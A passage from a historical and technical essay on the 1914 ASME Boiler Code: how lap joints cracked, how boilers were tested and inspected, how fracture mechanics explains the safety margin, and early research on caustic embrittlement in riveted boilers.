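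The calculation for rivets used the diameter of the hole as the diameter of the rivet, so each rivet had to fill its hole completely. Under the Code, shops were to drive rivets by machine wherever possible and keep the pressure on while the rivets cooled. Workers then calked the seam, hammering down the plate edge to make the joint tight. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Inspection of Riveted Boilers* notes that calking also helps prevent corrosion cracks inside the seam.

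### How a lap joint cracks

None of these rules removed the lap joint's main weakness, which is that it bends under pressure. It bends because the forces pulling on its two plates are about one plate thickness out of line. Barraclough, Gibson and colleagues treat it as an unsymmetrical joint in *Boiler Explosions as Affected by Unsymmetrical Riveted Joints*.

The bending can be severe. The Stanley Institute's manual gives a standard formula for a load that acts off-centre, which for a flat plate becomes:

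highest stress = average stress × (1 + 6m ÷ t)

Here t is the plate's thickness and m is the distance between the load and the middle of the plate. If each plate in a lap joint takes half of the offset, m is half of t, and the highest stress is four times the average. At the average stress of 8,800 psi in the earlier example, the highest stress would be 35,200 psi, well above the minimum yield point of 27,500 psi. This is an upper estimate, because the joint turns slightly as it bends, which reduces the offset. But a seam could still suffer local damage at a pressure that the calculation allowed.

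The extra tension falls on the touching faces of the plates, so cracks tend to start there. The joint straightens a little each time the fireman raises steam and springs back when the pressure drops. Each movement can make a small crack slightly deeper. Corrosion can help the crack grow by eating pits and grooves into the plate at the edge of the lap.

The passage from Hartford's magazine describes how boiler shops often started the crack while shaping the plate. Rolls curved a flat plate into a cylinder but lost their grip on the last five or six inches, which stayed nearly straight and stuck out from the shell. One worker held a sledgehammer against the projecting edge while another struck the shell from inside until the lap bent into place. Shops usually did this cold because hot plates tended to buckle. The hammering could strain the steel past its elastic limit, with the worst strain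 near the edge of the overlap or along a row of rivet holes.

The magazine illustrated the result with a piece of plate from a 48-inch boiler that was still in service and seemed in good condition. The inner plate hid the cracks from anyone inside, and asbestos insulation covered the seam outside. When someone broke the piece along the cracks, the broken face was almost entirely black, the colour of an old crack. Bright spots of fresh metal appeared only every two or three inches, so the plate had no strength left for a considerable distance.

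### The Rochester explosion of 1897

On 22 November 1897, a boiler at the Graves Elevator Works in Rochester, New York, exploded at its usual pressure of 90 psi. It was four years old, 66 inches across and 16 feet long, and American Machinist described it as well made and well maintained. The explosion blew the boiler practically to pieces and killed the two people in the boiler room. They were the fireman and Patrick Shields, a Hartford inspector who had arrived less than five minutes earlier to check the gauges and valves.

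According to Hartford's president, J. M. Allen, the company's chief inspector examined the fragments and concluded that a crack under the overlap had caused the explosion. The steel was apparently not to blame, because strips from the edges of the plates had passed thorough tests before the shop built the boiler. Nobody had noticed a leak. Hartford had found several similar cracks in other boilers.

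As at Brockton, Hartford had an interest in blaming a hidden crack, and everyone who could have read the gauge just before the boiler failed was dead. But an ordinary pressure and a young, well-kept boiler fit a hidden crack better than neglect. Allen was less sure how the crack had started. He suspected hammering, but he didn't know whether the shop that built this boiler had hammered its plates.

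Allen also wrote that Hartford had sent printed warnings about hammering to boiler makers across the country. That was more than seven years before the crack at Brockton, so the trade knew about the danger but kept building lap joints.

### Why a larger factor was not enough

A larger safety factor lets a crack grow only slightly deeper before the seam fails. Suppose a long crack grows through the plate along the line of rivet holes, and the seam fails when the remaining metal can no longer carry the average load. With a factor of five, the seam fails when the crack is 80 percent of the way through and one-fifth of the thickness is left. With a factor of six, the crack can go 83 percent of the way, and with eight, 87.5 percent. Going from five to six lowers the boiler's allowed pressure by a sixth but lets the crack grow by only another 3 percent of the plate's thickness.

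A real seam would fail earlier than this, because bending adds to the stress on the remaining metal. But lower pressure also bends the joint less each time, so the crack should grow more slowly. The owner may gain years, but the crack remains hidden.

### What the Code did about lap joints

For new power boilers, the Code banned lengthwise lap joints on any shell or drum more than 36 inches across and required butt joints with straps on both sides instead. Smaller shells could have lap joints, but at no more than 100 psi. Boilers used only to heat buildings with steam could have lap joints on shells up to 60 inches across, at no more than 15 psi.

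The Code doesn't explain the choice of 36 inches, but these limits kept the load on a lap joint fairly small. The pull on each inch of a lengthwise seam is the pressure times the radius. In a 36-inch shell at 100 psi it is 1,800 pounds, and in a 60-inch heating boiler at 15 psi it is 450. In the 72-inch boiler from the earlier worked example, which runs at 122 psi, it is about 4,400. Smaller boilers also hold less hot water, so they do less damage if they burst.

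A butt-and-strap joint allows the shell to be a true circle, as a letter in Farm Collector points out, and the pull passes nearly straight from one plate to the other. The outermost rivets in the Code's example go through only one strap, so the joint still bends a little there. The committee also addressed the hammering by requiring shops to shape the straps and the ends of the shell plates "by pressure, not blows", close to the remedy Hartford's magazine had recommended.

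The ban left thousands of lap-joint boilers in service, and later rules were meant to make their cracks easier to find. For steam locomotives, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Lap-joint seam boilers* requires owners to remove enough insulation and tubes each year for an inspector to examine the whole joint from both sides. Under the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Special Inspection of Lap Seam Boilers*, a lap-seam return tubular boiler more than 36 inches across may run above 50 psi only if the owner removes tubes and brickwork for a similar inspection after every five years under steam.

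Washington State's *WAC 296-104-510* (2003) forbids repairs to a lap-seam crack and requires the owner to stop using the shell immediately. California also requires the shell to be retired permanently, and it extends the rule to butt-and-strap boilers because the same type of crack can occur in them.

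## Tests, safety valves and inspectors

A new boiler's strength came from good steel and sound seams. The Code also needed rules to check that strength in the finished boiler, keep the pressure within its limit, and keep the water above the hot plates. States that adopted the Code added inspectors, who could lower a boiler's pressure or shut it down.

### The hydrostatic test

The Code required a hydrostatic test of every finished power boiler at one and a half times its allowable working pressure. The boiler in the worked example had a limit of 122 psi, so it had to hold 183 psi. The tester could exceed that pressure by at most 6 percent, up to 194 psi.

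Testers used water because it hardly compresses, so if a seam gives way, a little water escapes and the pressure is gone. Testing with steam was dangerous. According to the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company's *The Locomotive*, a small boiler exploded during a test at a shop in Joslyn, Missouri, in November 1889. It killed one of the two men who were buying it and scalded the shop's owner and two of his sons.

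The safety valves would have opened during the test, so the tester had to remove them or clamp them shut. The Code forbade screwing down the valve springs instead. It gave no reason, but a tightened spring is harder to notice afterwards than a clamp, so a boiler could have gone into service with its valves still set for the test pressure.

### How weak a boiler could pass

The test goes up to one and a half times the working pressure. With a safety factor of five, it therefore bursts a boiler only if the real strength has fallen below:

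1.5 ÷ 5 = 0.30, or 30 percent of the calculated strength

The test showed only that a boiler's real safety factor was at least 1.5 on that day, not that it was five, so a boiler with a third of its calculated strength would pass.

The larger safety factors for suspect old boilers lowered the test pressure along with the working pressure, so the test could miss more severe weakness. At a factor of four, the test bursts a boiler whose actual strength is below 37.5 percent of its calculated strength, while at eight a boiler can fall to about 19 percent and still pass. A pass still showed the owner that the boiler could hold one and a half times the pressure he meant to use, but it told him less about the condition of the shell.

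A boiler with a growing crack could easily pass the pressure test. The long crack in the earlier example breaks a seam at working pressure once it is 80 percent of the way through the plate, and at test pressure once it is 70 percent through. A slightly shallower crack than that would survive the test, and in half-inch plate it would then have to grow only about a twentieth of an inch to burst the boiler in ordinary service.

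Weakness over a wide area could show up sooner, as permanent stretching. If corrosion had thinned the plate at the seam of the example boiler to 60 percent of its original thickness, the test would bring the steel there to its minimum yield point. An inspector who measured the shell before and after the test might then notice that it had stretched. The 1914 rules didn't require this measurement.

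The hydrostatic test was much better at finding leaks and gross mistakes in the shop, such as a badly fitted tube, than at showing how a boiler would hold up in service. It couldn't reproduce the strain of uneven heating, because the boiler was not fired during the test, and it couldn't predict corrosion.

The Code relied more on testing for parts whose strength nobody could calculate well. It capped water-tube boilers with cast-iron headers (the boxes that join the ends of the tubes) at 160 psi. A header that the maker tested to destruction had to withstand 1,200 psi, and every new header had to hold 400 psi. A later edition, which the Wisconsin Legislature publishes, more generally requires the maker to build and test a full-sized sample of any part whose strength can't be calculated with reasonable accuracy.

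### Safety valves

A boiler makes steam as long as the fire burns, so if the engine stops and nobody damps the fire, steam builds up and the pressure climbs. A safety valve limits the pressure with a spring that holds a disc over an opening until the steam pushes hard enough to lift the disc and escape.

The text that the California Industrial Accident Commission reprinted required at least two safety valves on a boiler, unless one valve of three inches or less was enough. At least one had to open at or below the allowable working pressure, and the others could open up to 3 percent above it. Together they had to release all the steam the boiler could make without letting the pressure rise more than 6 percent above the allowable pressure. For the worked boiler, that maximum is about 130 psi, and the calculated bursting pressure is still 4.7 times as high.

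The last requirement matters because a valve can open at the right pressure and still be too small. The Code required valves that could release at least 5 pounds of steam an hour for each square foot of heating surface in a fire-tube boiler, and 6 in a water-tube boiler. A fire-tube boiler with 1,500 square feet of heating surface needed valves for 7,500 pounds an hour. At 125 psi, two 3½-inch valves could release about 9,650 pounds an hour if their discs lifted 0.09 inches.

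An owner could also check the valves directly by closing every other steam outlet and forcing the fire as hard as possible. If the pressure stayed within the 6 percent limit, the valves were large enough. This tested the whole arrangement under close to the worst conditions and, unlike the hydrostatic test, took the boiler up to the limit that mattered.

Most of the other rules were meant to keep safety valves from being disabled. The code banned any other valve between the safety valve and the boiler, or in the discharge pipe, because someone might leave it closed. The discharge pipe needed a drain so that water couldn't collect in it. The safety valve's disc and seat couldn't be made of iron or steel, presumably because they might rust together, and each valve needed a lever for lifting the disc by hand.

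The steam gauge showed the fireman the pressure before the safety valve opened. Its dial had to read to at least one and a half times the working pressure limit, and the boiler needed a connection for a second gauge so an inspector could check the first one under steam.

### Low water and the fusible plug

A safety valve gives little protection against low water, because plate that is not covered by water can fail at normal pressure. The Code therefore required a water glass, an upright glass tube that shows the boiler's water level. The lowest visible part of the tube had to be at least two inches above the lowest safe level, so if the fireman could see water in the glass, the boiler had at least that much margin.

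A boiler's water gauge glass can give a false reading if its pipes clog or someone closes them. Any shut-off valves on those pipes had to be locked or sealed open. Most boilers also needed three small taps at different heights, which let out water or steam depending on the water level. Plants of more than 50 horsepower that depended on a pump or injector for their water needed a second pump or injector.

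If the fireman missed all this, a fusible plug might still save the boiler. Massachusetts had made plugs compulsory, but the Code regulated them only "if used". The US Navy avoided them because it thought safety devices encouraged negligence.

It was also uncertain whether the plugs worked. In May 1914 a boiler exploded on the steamship Jefferson and killed several people. Low water had overheated the plates, but the plug in that part of the boiler hadn't melted. Burgess and Merica (1915) report in *An Investigation of Fusible Tin Boiler Plugs* that the US Bureau of Standards sawed the plug open and found that almost all the tin had turned into tin oxide, which melts above 2,900°F, a higher temperature than the melting point of the boiler's steel.

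The Bureau then examined about 100 other plugs that had been in service for four months to a year. Seven contained enough oxide or other solid matter to hold back the steam after the tin melted. Burgess and Merica traced one type of oxidation to zinc in the tin. Federal rules for ships called for very pure tin from Banka, in the Dutch East Indies, and manufacturers had to swear that they used it. Only six of the 35 plugs the Bureau analysed contained any high-grade tin.

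The Code's specification would probably not have excluded the defective plugs. It required tin that melted between 400 and 500°F, and the lowest melting point in the Bureau's tables was 428°F. The Bureau's results mean that an unmelted plug, like the one at Brockton, is weaker evidence against low water than it seems, though the investigators there also had the crack as evidence.

### From the boiler shop to the boiler room

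The steel mill tested and stamped the plates before the boiler shop started work. The Code then required a shop inspection of each power boiler, but not of ordinary heating boilers. ASME's stamp went on last and meant that the boiler followed the rules "in every detail". On a return tubular boiler, it went on the front end, above the middle rows of tubes, where an inspector could find it.

The Code didn't provide inspectors, but California's draft orders show how a state could provide them. Under the orders, a state-certified inspector had to examine and stamp each new boiler before it was installed. Each boiler in use then had to be inspected every year, inside and out.

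The owner got fourteen days' notice of an inspection. He had to let the furnace cool, drain and wash the boiler, take off its covers and remove the steam gauge for testing. If insulation hid the lengthwise seams and there was no other way to learn their dimensions, he had to strip off enough of it for the inspector to measure the rivets. The Code required manholes, which made the inspection possible. A return tubular boiler 48 inches or more across needed one above the tubes and one below, since an inspector inside couldn't get past the tubes.

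Inspectors relied much more on looking than on pressure tests. In November 1889, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company examined 3,552 boilers inside and out and gave 640 a hydrostatic test. California's draft called for a pressure test only "if necessary" and barred everyone except certified inspectors from taking a boiler above its working limit.

After each inspection, the inspector issued a certificate stating the highest pressure allowed for the next year. The owner had to post it under glass in the engine or boiler room, where the fireman could compare it with the gauge. If corrosion had taken a sixteenth of an inch from the plate of the boiler in the worked example, the inspector could put the new thickness into the formula and lower the limit from 122 psi to 107. A crack in a lengthwise seam reduced the limit to zero. Between inspections, the owner had to report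 any defect that affected safety, and the orders banned anyone from tampering with a safety valve.

The draft exempted farm boilers, locomotives in interstate commerce, boilers under federal control and very small low-pressure boilers from these requirements. The farm exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds. The 1890 issue of The Locomotive that covered the Missouri accident reported two explosions of farm engines within three days, which killed at least four people. According to Cook, the farm exemption was gone by 1925.

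### Why an insurer looked for defects

California accepted reports from city, county and insurance inspectors instead of inspecting every boiler itself. These inspectors had to pass the state's examination and send the state a copy of each report within 21 days. California even accepted inspectors who worked for the company that owned the boiler, although certified inspectors could have no other job.

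An insurer had a better reason to be strict than the owner's employee did, because the insurer paid for explosions. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an account of the business on its fiftieth anniversary in America, reports that in Hartford's early years a plant with two boilers might have paid $40 a year for $4,000 of insurance. One total loss would then use up a hundred years of that plant's premiums. Inspection took about half of all premium income. Fitch warned that a company that cut its spending on inspection risked a proportionally much larger rise in losses.

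Insurers' incentive to prevent explosions had also grown. The early policies covered boilers, machinery and buildings up to small fixed amounts, and the insurer paid nothing extra if an explosion killed people. By Fitch's time, one policy could run to several hundred thousand dollars and cover the owner's liability for deaths and injuries.

But insurers also wanted to keep their customers. Thirteen American companies sold boiler insurance by then, and an owner who disliked a strict inspector could look for another insurer. To deal with this, California's draft required insurers to report immediately every boiler they refused or stopped covering, and to give the reason. The state could then find out about the boiler before its owner quietly started using it again. Hartford alone, by Cook's figures, condemned 29,978 boilers between 1866 and 1920.

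Insurers helped write these rules. Hartford had a seat on both committees that drafted California's orders, and a second insurer sat on the one in Los Angeles. Insurers stood to gain from a rule that let their customers skip the state's inspection. The state gained too, because it could use a trained staff that it didn't have to pay.

### The defects of 1915

Fitch reprinted Hartford's count of the defects its inspectors found in 1915, the year the Code came out. The table combines some of Hartford's categories.

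| Defect | Found | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Scale and sediment | 69,481 | 3,520 |
| Corrosion and grooving | 31,433 | 2,101 |
| Defective tubes, or leaks around them | 25,826 | 8,158 |
| Pressure gauges defective or missing | 7,998 | 1,090 |
| Defective riveting, or leaks at seams | 6,576 | 694 |
| Water gauges defective | 4,203 | 733 |
| Fractured plates and heads | 3,371 | 535 |
| Safety valves overloaded or defective | 3,150 | 856 |
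| Low water | 412 | 118 |
| Other | 26,542 | 4,272 |
| Total | 178,992 | 22,077 |

About one defect in eight was dangerous. Many of the others were routine buildup, such as the scale that hard water leaves on the plates. Scale keeps the water from cooling the plates properly, but an owner could remove it by cleaning the boiler.

Safety valves and gauges account for about an eighth of the dangerous defects. These defects are serious because a faulty valve or gauge goes unnoticed until someone needs it. In 1,489 cases the safety valve was overloaded, so it would have opened too late. The valve rules therefore did little good unless someone checked the valves afterwards.

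The count is a limited measure of how safe American boilers were. It covers only the boilers that Hartford inspected, and uninsured boilers may well have been worse. The 3,371 fractures also leave out every crack the inspectors missed, including those hidden under lap joints.

### How California adopted the Code

In 1913 California's legislature gave the Industrial Accident Commission the job of writing safety standards for some twenty industries, instead of putting boiler rules in a statute. Cook traces this system to Wisconsin. The law stayed broad, and the Commission could change the details without going back to the legislature.

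The Commission appointed one committee in San Francisco and another in Los Angeles. The unpaid members represented boiler makers, unions, insurers, city officials and two companies that used boilers, Standard Oil and Southern California Edison. They met in 1915 and 1916, and the Commission then printed the draft and held public hearings.

Adopting ASME's Code was controversial, but according to Cook the only real objection was western manufacturers' fear of eastern competition. He says the draft changed little after the Commission explained it. One change raised the exemption for small low-pressure boilers from 8 horsepower to 12. The final orders took effect on 1 January 1917.

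Changing only the rules for existing boilers was a sensible compromise, because an old boiler in a Fresno cannery mostly affected California. By 1921, Detroit and every state in Cook's table except Massachusetts used ASME's rules for new boilers.

### One inspector for every state

Some duplication remained under a common code because each state could still require its own inspector and stamp. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes C. E. Gorton, who chaired a society that campaigned for uniform boiler laws and said he had seen a boiler with twenty-two stamps.

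In June 1919 Carl Myers, Ohio's chief boiler inspector, proposed that all the states set inspectors the same examination, so that an official in California could trust an inspection in an Ohio boiler shop. On 2 December Myers and six other chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to write common qualifications. ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology* dates the founding to February 1919, but the Board's own December date is more likely to be right, since Myers only began planning the Board in June.

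Myers summed up the aim in 1921 as "one code, one inspector, and one stamp." The Board held its first general meeting in Detroit that February and issued its first commissions, or licences, to inspectors the same year. Makers could register a boiler with the Board and file a report on its construction for a fee of 25 cents to $3, depending on the boiler's size. By 1924, according to Brennan, 75 makers could register boilers, 338 inspectors held commissions and 20,000 boilers had the Board's stamp. In its 1925 orders, California began to require a score of 75 percent on the Board's examination.

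The Board could not make a state accept its inspectors, but its members were the officials who enforced the law in their own states and cities, so an agreement among them had much the same effect.

### Questions and revisions

The committee that wrote the Code expected to have to change it. In its letter of February 1915, it asked ASME to appoint a permanent committee to revise the rules "as the state of the art advances" and to hold a meeting at least every two years where anyone with an interest could speak.

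When makers and inspectors couldn't wait two years, they could write to the committee to ask how a rule applied to a particular boiler. The committee agreed on a reply, and once ASME's council had approved it, the society printed it in its journal for everyone to use.

The safety-valve rule shows why they needed this. It limited the rise in pressure to 6 percent above the allowable working pressure "or" 6 percent above the highest setting of any valve. For the boiler in the worked example, the first reading gives a limit of about 130 psi. If one valve opens at 3 percent above the working pressure, the second gives 133. Until someone asked which reading was correct, inspectors in Ohio and California could reasonably have enforced different limits.

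ASME also brought in the people who enforced the rules. In October 1916 it formed a conference committee of representatives from the states and cities that had adopted the Code or were about to. In 1921 it let the National Board appoint a member to the Boiler Code Committee, and the Board chose Myers.

The committee's changes to the code didn't automatically become law. California's orders had adopted the 1914 edition by name, and the state didn't revise them until 1925, when it adopted the 1924 edition.

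## What the margin covered and what it missed

Engineers in 1914 understood most of the ways a boiler could fail, and they had decades of experiments behind them. But they couldn't calculate how large a crack a shell could withstand, so it was partly luck that the Code's limits held.

### What engineers knew in 1914

Boiler experiments had started more than eighty years earlier. In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a society of Philadelphia mechanics and scientists, formed a committee on steamboat explosions, and the US Treasury paid for its experiments. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the federal government had never funded private research before.

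The committee tested popular explanations of the time for boiler explosions. One was that a boiler short of water stored up so much heat that any water added to it would flash into steam and burst it. When the committee added water to an overheated boiler, the pressure fell, and adding more water made it fall further. Steamboat men on the western rivers believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. The committee slowly raised the pressure in a boiler at an abandoned quarry, and the boiler exploded. Other tests showed that metal not covered by water weakened as it heated and cooled.

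Engineers also had measurements of strength. Fairbairn began testing plates and riveted joints in 1838 but was too busy to publish the results until 1850, in *An Experimental Inquiry into the Strength of Wrought-Iron Plates*. In the 1850s and 1860s August Wöhler, a German railway engineer, loaded pieces of iron and steel repeatedly and found that they could break at stresses well below what they would bear in a single pull.

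The last piece came in 1913, when the British engineer Charles Inglis calculated the stress around an elliptical hole in a plate. If the hole has length 2a across the direction of pull and width 2b along it, the highest stress is:

highest stress = average stress × (1 + 2a ÷ b)

For a round rivet hole, a equals b and the highest stress is three times the average. For a slot ten times as long as it is wide, it is 21 times the average. A crack is like a slot with almost no width, so the calculated stress at its tip is enormous. Inspectors knew that steel didn't always break where the calculated stress passed its tensile strength. If it did, even a tiny sharp crack would break a plate under almost any load, but Hartford had cut badly cracked plate out of a boiler that was still working. Inglis's result explained why cracks were dangerous, but it couldn't be used to predict which ones would grow.

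### Griffith's energy argument

A. A. Griffith, an engineer at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, ran into the same problem while studying scratches on machine parts. Inglis's method predicted that a scratch 0.0001 inch deep would weaken a one-inch shaft as much as a groove of the same shape 0.01 inch deep. Tests showed that smaller scratches did less harm, so either the calculated stresses were wrong or the rule for predicting when a part would break was wrong.

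In *The Phenomena of Rupture and Flow in Solids*, Griffith (1920) tested whether the stress calculation or the rule for breaking was wrong. He scratched a spiral into a soft iron wire and pulled it, and the scratches made the wire twist. At a quarter to a third of the load that would permanently stretch the whole wire, some of the twist remained after he removed the load. The metal at the scratches had therefore reached its elastic limit early, as the stress calculation predicted, so the rule for breaking was wrong.

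Griffith replaced it with a comparison of energies. Take a wide plate under a steady pull σ, with a crack of length 2a running straight across the pull. A stretched plate stores energy like a spring, and a crack lets the metal on either side of it relax. For each unit of plate thickness, the energy released is:

πσ²a² ÷ E

Here E is the stiffness of the material. But making a crack also takes energy, because the material has to be pulled apart to form two new faces. If each unit of new surface takes energy γ, the total energy needed is 4aγ.

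The energy released grows with the square of the crack's length, while the cost grows only in proportion to it. A short crack therefore stays where it is, because growing would cost more than it released. If the crack gets slightly longer, the release goes up at a rate of 2πσ²a ÷ E and the cost at a rate of 4γ. Setting these equal gives the stress at which the crack runs, in the form found in Princeton University's *Griffith, Griffith Fracture*:

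σ = √(2Eγ ÷ (πa))

Griffith checked his theory on glass, which stays elastic until it breaks. The metallurgist John Knott traces every later attempt to calculate the fracture strength of real materials to Griffith's paper (Knott 2015, a commentary also titled *phenomena of rupture and flow in solids*).

The formula didn't work for boiler steel as it stood. When steel cracks, the metal near the tip stretches permanently, and this takes far more energy than making the new surfaces. George Irwin, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, found a practical way round this in 1957. Multiply both sides of Griffith's equation by √(πa), and the left side depends only on the load and the crack, while the right side depends only on the material. Irwin called the left side the stress intensity:

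K = σ√(πa)

A crack spreads rapidly when its stress intensity, K, reaches the material's fracture toughness. Engineers can measure toughness by breaking a sample that already has a crack, so they don't need to know where all the energy goes. The Code's committee lacked this rule, which came more than forty years after the first edition.

### The crack that a factor of five allows

The stress at the seam of the worked boiler is 11,000 psi, or about 76 megapascals (MPa). Suppose its steel has a fracture toughness of 50 MPa√m. Then:

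a = (50 ÷ 76)² ÷ π = 0.138 metres

The whole crack is 2a long, so a crack through the plate would have to reach about 28 cm, or 11 inches, before it spread suddenly. This critical length is inversely proportional to the square of the stress. If the owner doubled the pressure, it would fall to about 7 cm, while doubling the safety factor would make it four times as long.

The fracture toughness of 50 is an assumed value, since nobody measured toughness in 1914. A value of 35 would halve the critical crack length, and 100 would quadruple it. Mild steel is also tougher when warm, and a boiler at 122 psi is at about 350°F, so a plate might survive a crack in service that would break it during a hydrostatic test with cold water.

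The formula also assumes a flat plate, but a boiler shell is curved and holds steam under pressure. The pressure pushes the edges of a lengthwise crack outward, which adds to the stress at its tips. The usual correction for this bulging multiplies the stress by √(1 + 1.61a² ÷ (Rt)), where R is the shell's radius and t its thickness. The next table applies this correction to the boiler in the worked example.

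| Safety factor | Stress at the seam (psi) | Critical crack, flat plate (cm) | Critical crack, with bulging (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 22,000 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 13,750 | 18 | 12 |
| 5 | 11,000 | 28 | 15 |
| 6 | 9,167 | 40 | 18 |
| 8 | 6,875 | 71 | 24 |

When bulging is included, raising the safety factor from four to eight only doubles the critical length, rather than quadrupling it as in the simple formula.

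Even the corrected figures are rough, and the real critical length could easily be half or twice the figure in the table. Half-inch plate is thin enough for the steel around a crack tip to stretch through the whole thickness, which usually makes the plate harder to break than a thick block of the same steel. Rivet holes make the plate easier to break, because a crack running along a seam has less metal to cut through.

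A larger factor also slows the growth of a crack before it becomes critical. In later tests on steel, each cycle of loading lengthened a fatigue crack by an amount roughly proportional to the cube of the change in K. By that rule, a crack in a boiler with a factor of five grows about half as fast as it would with a factor of four.

Engineers thought of the margin mainly as protection against too much pressure and too little strength, but it also protected boilers against cracks. This was not entirely luck, because many of the boilers whose record supported the factor of five must have had cracks that nobody had seen or could have analysed.

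The margin gave much weaker protection against lap-joint cracks, which worried Hartford most. A short crack that goes right through a plate leaks, so someone may notice it before it reaches 15 cm. A lap-joint crack can spread a long way along the seam while still only partway through the plate. By the time it breaks through, it may already be longer than any length in the table.

### Low water, blocked valves and corrosion

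A safety factor works well when the load or the strength differs from the estimate by a limited amount. If a problem keeps getting worse until the boiler fails, a larger factor mostly delays the failure, sometimes only briefly.

Low water was one danger the margin did not cover, because it left boiler plates exposed to the furnace without water to cool them. Mild steel weakens quickly above about 700°F, and at around 1,300°F it has perhaps a fifth of its strength left, which uses up the entire factor of five. Furnace gas is hotter than that, so an uncovered plate keeps heating. With a factor of eight, the plate could get perhaps a hundred degrees hotter before it failed.

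The remedy was to keep the plates covered with water, which required knowing the water level. Boiler attendants had long used small taps to check it. According to a passage quoted in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, an online discussion among mariners, the Franklin Institute found that the taps did not show the true level and that a glass tube was much more reliable if kept free of sediment. One mariner explained that hot water flashes into steam as it leaves the tap, so telling water from steam takes experience. The Code's rule that most boilers have both taps and a glass therefore had experimental support.

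The institute had also found a fault in fusible metal long before the Bureau of Standards sawed open the Jefferson's plug. French steamboats had to carry alloys that melted when the boiler got too hot. According to Invention & Technology, steam pressure could squeeze out some of the alloy's ingredients, making it less reliable. Alexander Bache, who supervised the tests, suggested enclosing the alloy in a metal tube so that heat could reach it but pressure couldn't.

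A blocked safety valve no longer limits the pressure in the boiler. Suppose the boiler in the worked example holds seven tons of water and has a fire hot enough to make 7,500 pounds of steam an hour. If every outlet is shut, the pressure takes roughly twenty minutes to climb from 122 psi to the calculated bursting pressure of 611 psi. With a safety factor of eight instead of five, the boiler would start from 76 psi and last about five minutes longer.

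As early as 1817, a panel appointed by Philadelphia's city council recommended that steamboats have two safety valves, one of them locked to prevent tampering. The state legislature ignored the proposal, and the Code's valve rules came almost a century later.

Corrosion is slower, so a margin can help for longer. If half-inch plate loses a sixty-fourth of an inch a year, a shell with a factor of five reaches its calculated bursting point after about 26 years. A factor of eight adds a little over two years. Lowering the pressure after each inspection restores the factor to five, which helps far more than the extra margin. This works only if someone can reach the thin spot and inspects it often enough.

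### Caustic embrittlement

In 1895 the owners of a plant at De Kalb, Illinois, found cracks in boiler drums they had installed only two years before. The cracks ran from rivet hole to rivet hole, and some of the rivet heads had broken off. The owners put in new boilers, and those cracked too. Similar drums elsewhere had no such trouble.

More cases followed in central Illinois, where a boiler exploded at an ice plant in Champaign in 1899 and another exploded at Bloomington in 1912. Investigators at Bloomington found no sign of excessive pressure and nothing wrong with the steel. At the University of Illinois power plant, boilers that went into service in 1911 had cracked so badly by 1915 that the university had to replace them. *Embrittlement in Boilers* (Straub, 1930) gives the fullest account of the research that followed and draws on nearly 400 cracked boilers.

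The first useful clue came from insurers' and makers' records, which showed that the cracked boilers were clustered in one part of Illinois, while boilers built at the same time and sent elsewhere were fine. This made bad steel or workmanship an unlikely cause. The affected plants used well water containing sodium bicarbonate and very little sulphate. In a hot boiler, sodium bicarbonate breaks down into sodium carbonate and then into sodium hydroxide, or caustic soda. The university began treating its water with sulphuric acid in 1915, and no more cracks developed there.

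"Embrittlement" is a misleading name, because the plate beside a crack is still ductile. Straub reports that strips cut from between the rivet holes, some within an eighth of an inch of a crack, showed no marked departure from the specification for boiler steel. The Code's tests on steel therefore could not have caught the problem, even if the mill had repeated them after the damage began. A microscope showed that these cracks ran between the tiny grains that make up steel, whereas corrosion and fatigue cracks cut straight across them.

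To reproduce the cracking, the researchers bent two steel strips over a rod, bolted them together and put them in hot caustic solution. The strips cracked within three days. But repeat tests gave inconsistent results, with only about one specimen in three cracking, because the bolted strips were under different amounts of stress. The team then built an apparatus with a spring that held each specimen at a known load. In one series of tests on boiler plate, with a strong solution and 500 psi of steam, the results were:

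| Stress on the specimen (psi) | Time to crack |
|---|---|
| 54,000 | 12 hours |
| 44,000 | 24 hours |
| 35,500 | 36 hours |
| 33,000 | No crack in 35 days |

The plate's yield point was about 35,200 psi, so cracking began at roughly the stress where permanent stretching begins. Stress alone was not enough to cause cracking, since a specimen at 48,600 psi in distilled water lasted 28 days without breaking.

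The laboratory solutions were much stronger than boiler water. Straub thought cracking was possible at about 100 grams of caustic soda per litre, but even that was about 15 times the concentration in the main body of many boilers. Boiler water can become that concentrated in the narrow gaps of a riveted seam, where water seeps in, some of it boils off, and the salts stay behind. In a fine glass tube that imitated such a gap, the concentration of a salt solution rose from 2 grams per litre to more than 150.

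The stress at the edge of a rivet hole was also higher than the stress calculated under the Code. Straub puts the stress between the holes at 11,000 to 12,000 psi for a boiler with a safety factor of about five, in line with the worked example. At the edge of a hole it is nearly three times as high, about 33,000 psi, which is close to the yield point even before adding any strain from riveting and calking.

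On these figures, a factor of ten would cut the pressure stress at the edge of the hole to about 16,500 psi, but it would not reduce the stress from the rivets themselves. When the researchers forced small rivets into holes in steel and put the pieces in hot caustic solution with no other load, cracks spread from the holes within three days.

Some boilers designed for 200 psi with a safety factor of six cracked in service at only 150 psi, where their actual factor was eight. Other boilers had run with factors below four without this kind of cracking. The difference was due to the water, which the pressure formula does not take into account.

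A set of rubber-recycling vessels provided a good test of whether poor workmanship was the main cause of cracking. These vessels cooked old rubber in strong caustic solution under pressure, and all of them were badly made, with misaligned holes and poorly driven rivets. The vessels used for inner tubes, where the caustic soda remained, cracked severely. Those used for tyre casings didn't crack, because the casings quickly turned the caustic soda into carbonate. Straub concluded that workmanship was not the main cause. His verdict is easier to believe because the power and gas companies that paid for his research were boiler users with little reason to excuse boiler makers.

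Some owners had made the problem worse by softening their water to control scale, the most common defect on Hartford's list in 1915. They used soda ash or minerals called zeolites, and if the untreated water had little sulphate, either treatment could leave the boiler with too much caustic soda in it. By 1930, cases linked to softened water were rising, while cases linked to natural well water were falling. Between 1925 and 1930 the investigators learned of about 60 more cracked boilers, which cost at least a million dollars to repair or replace.

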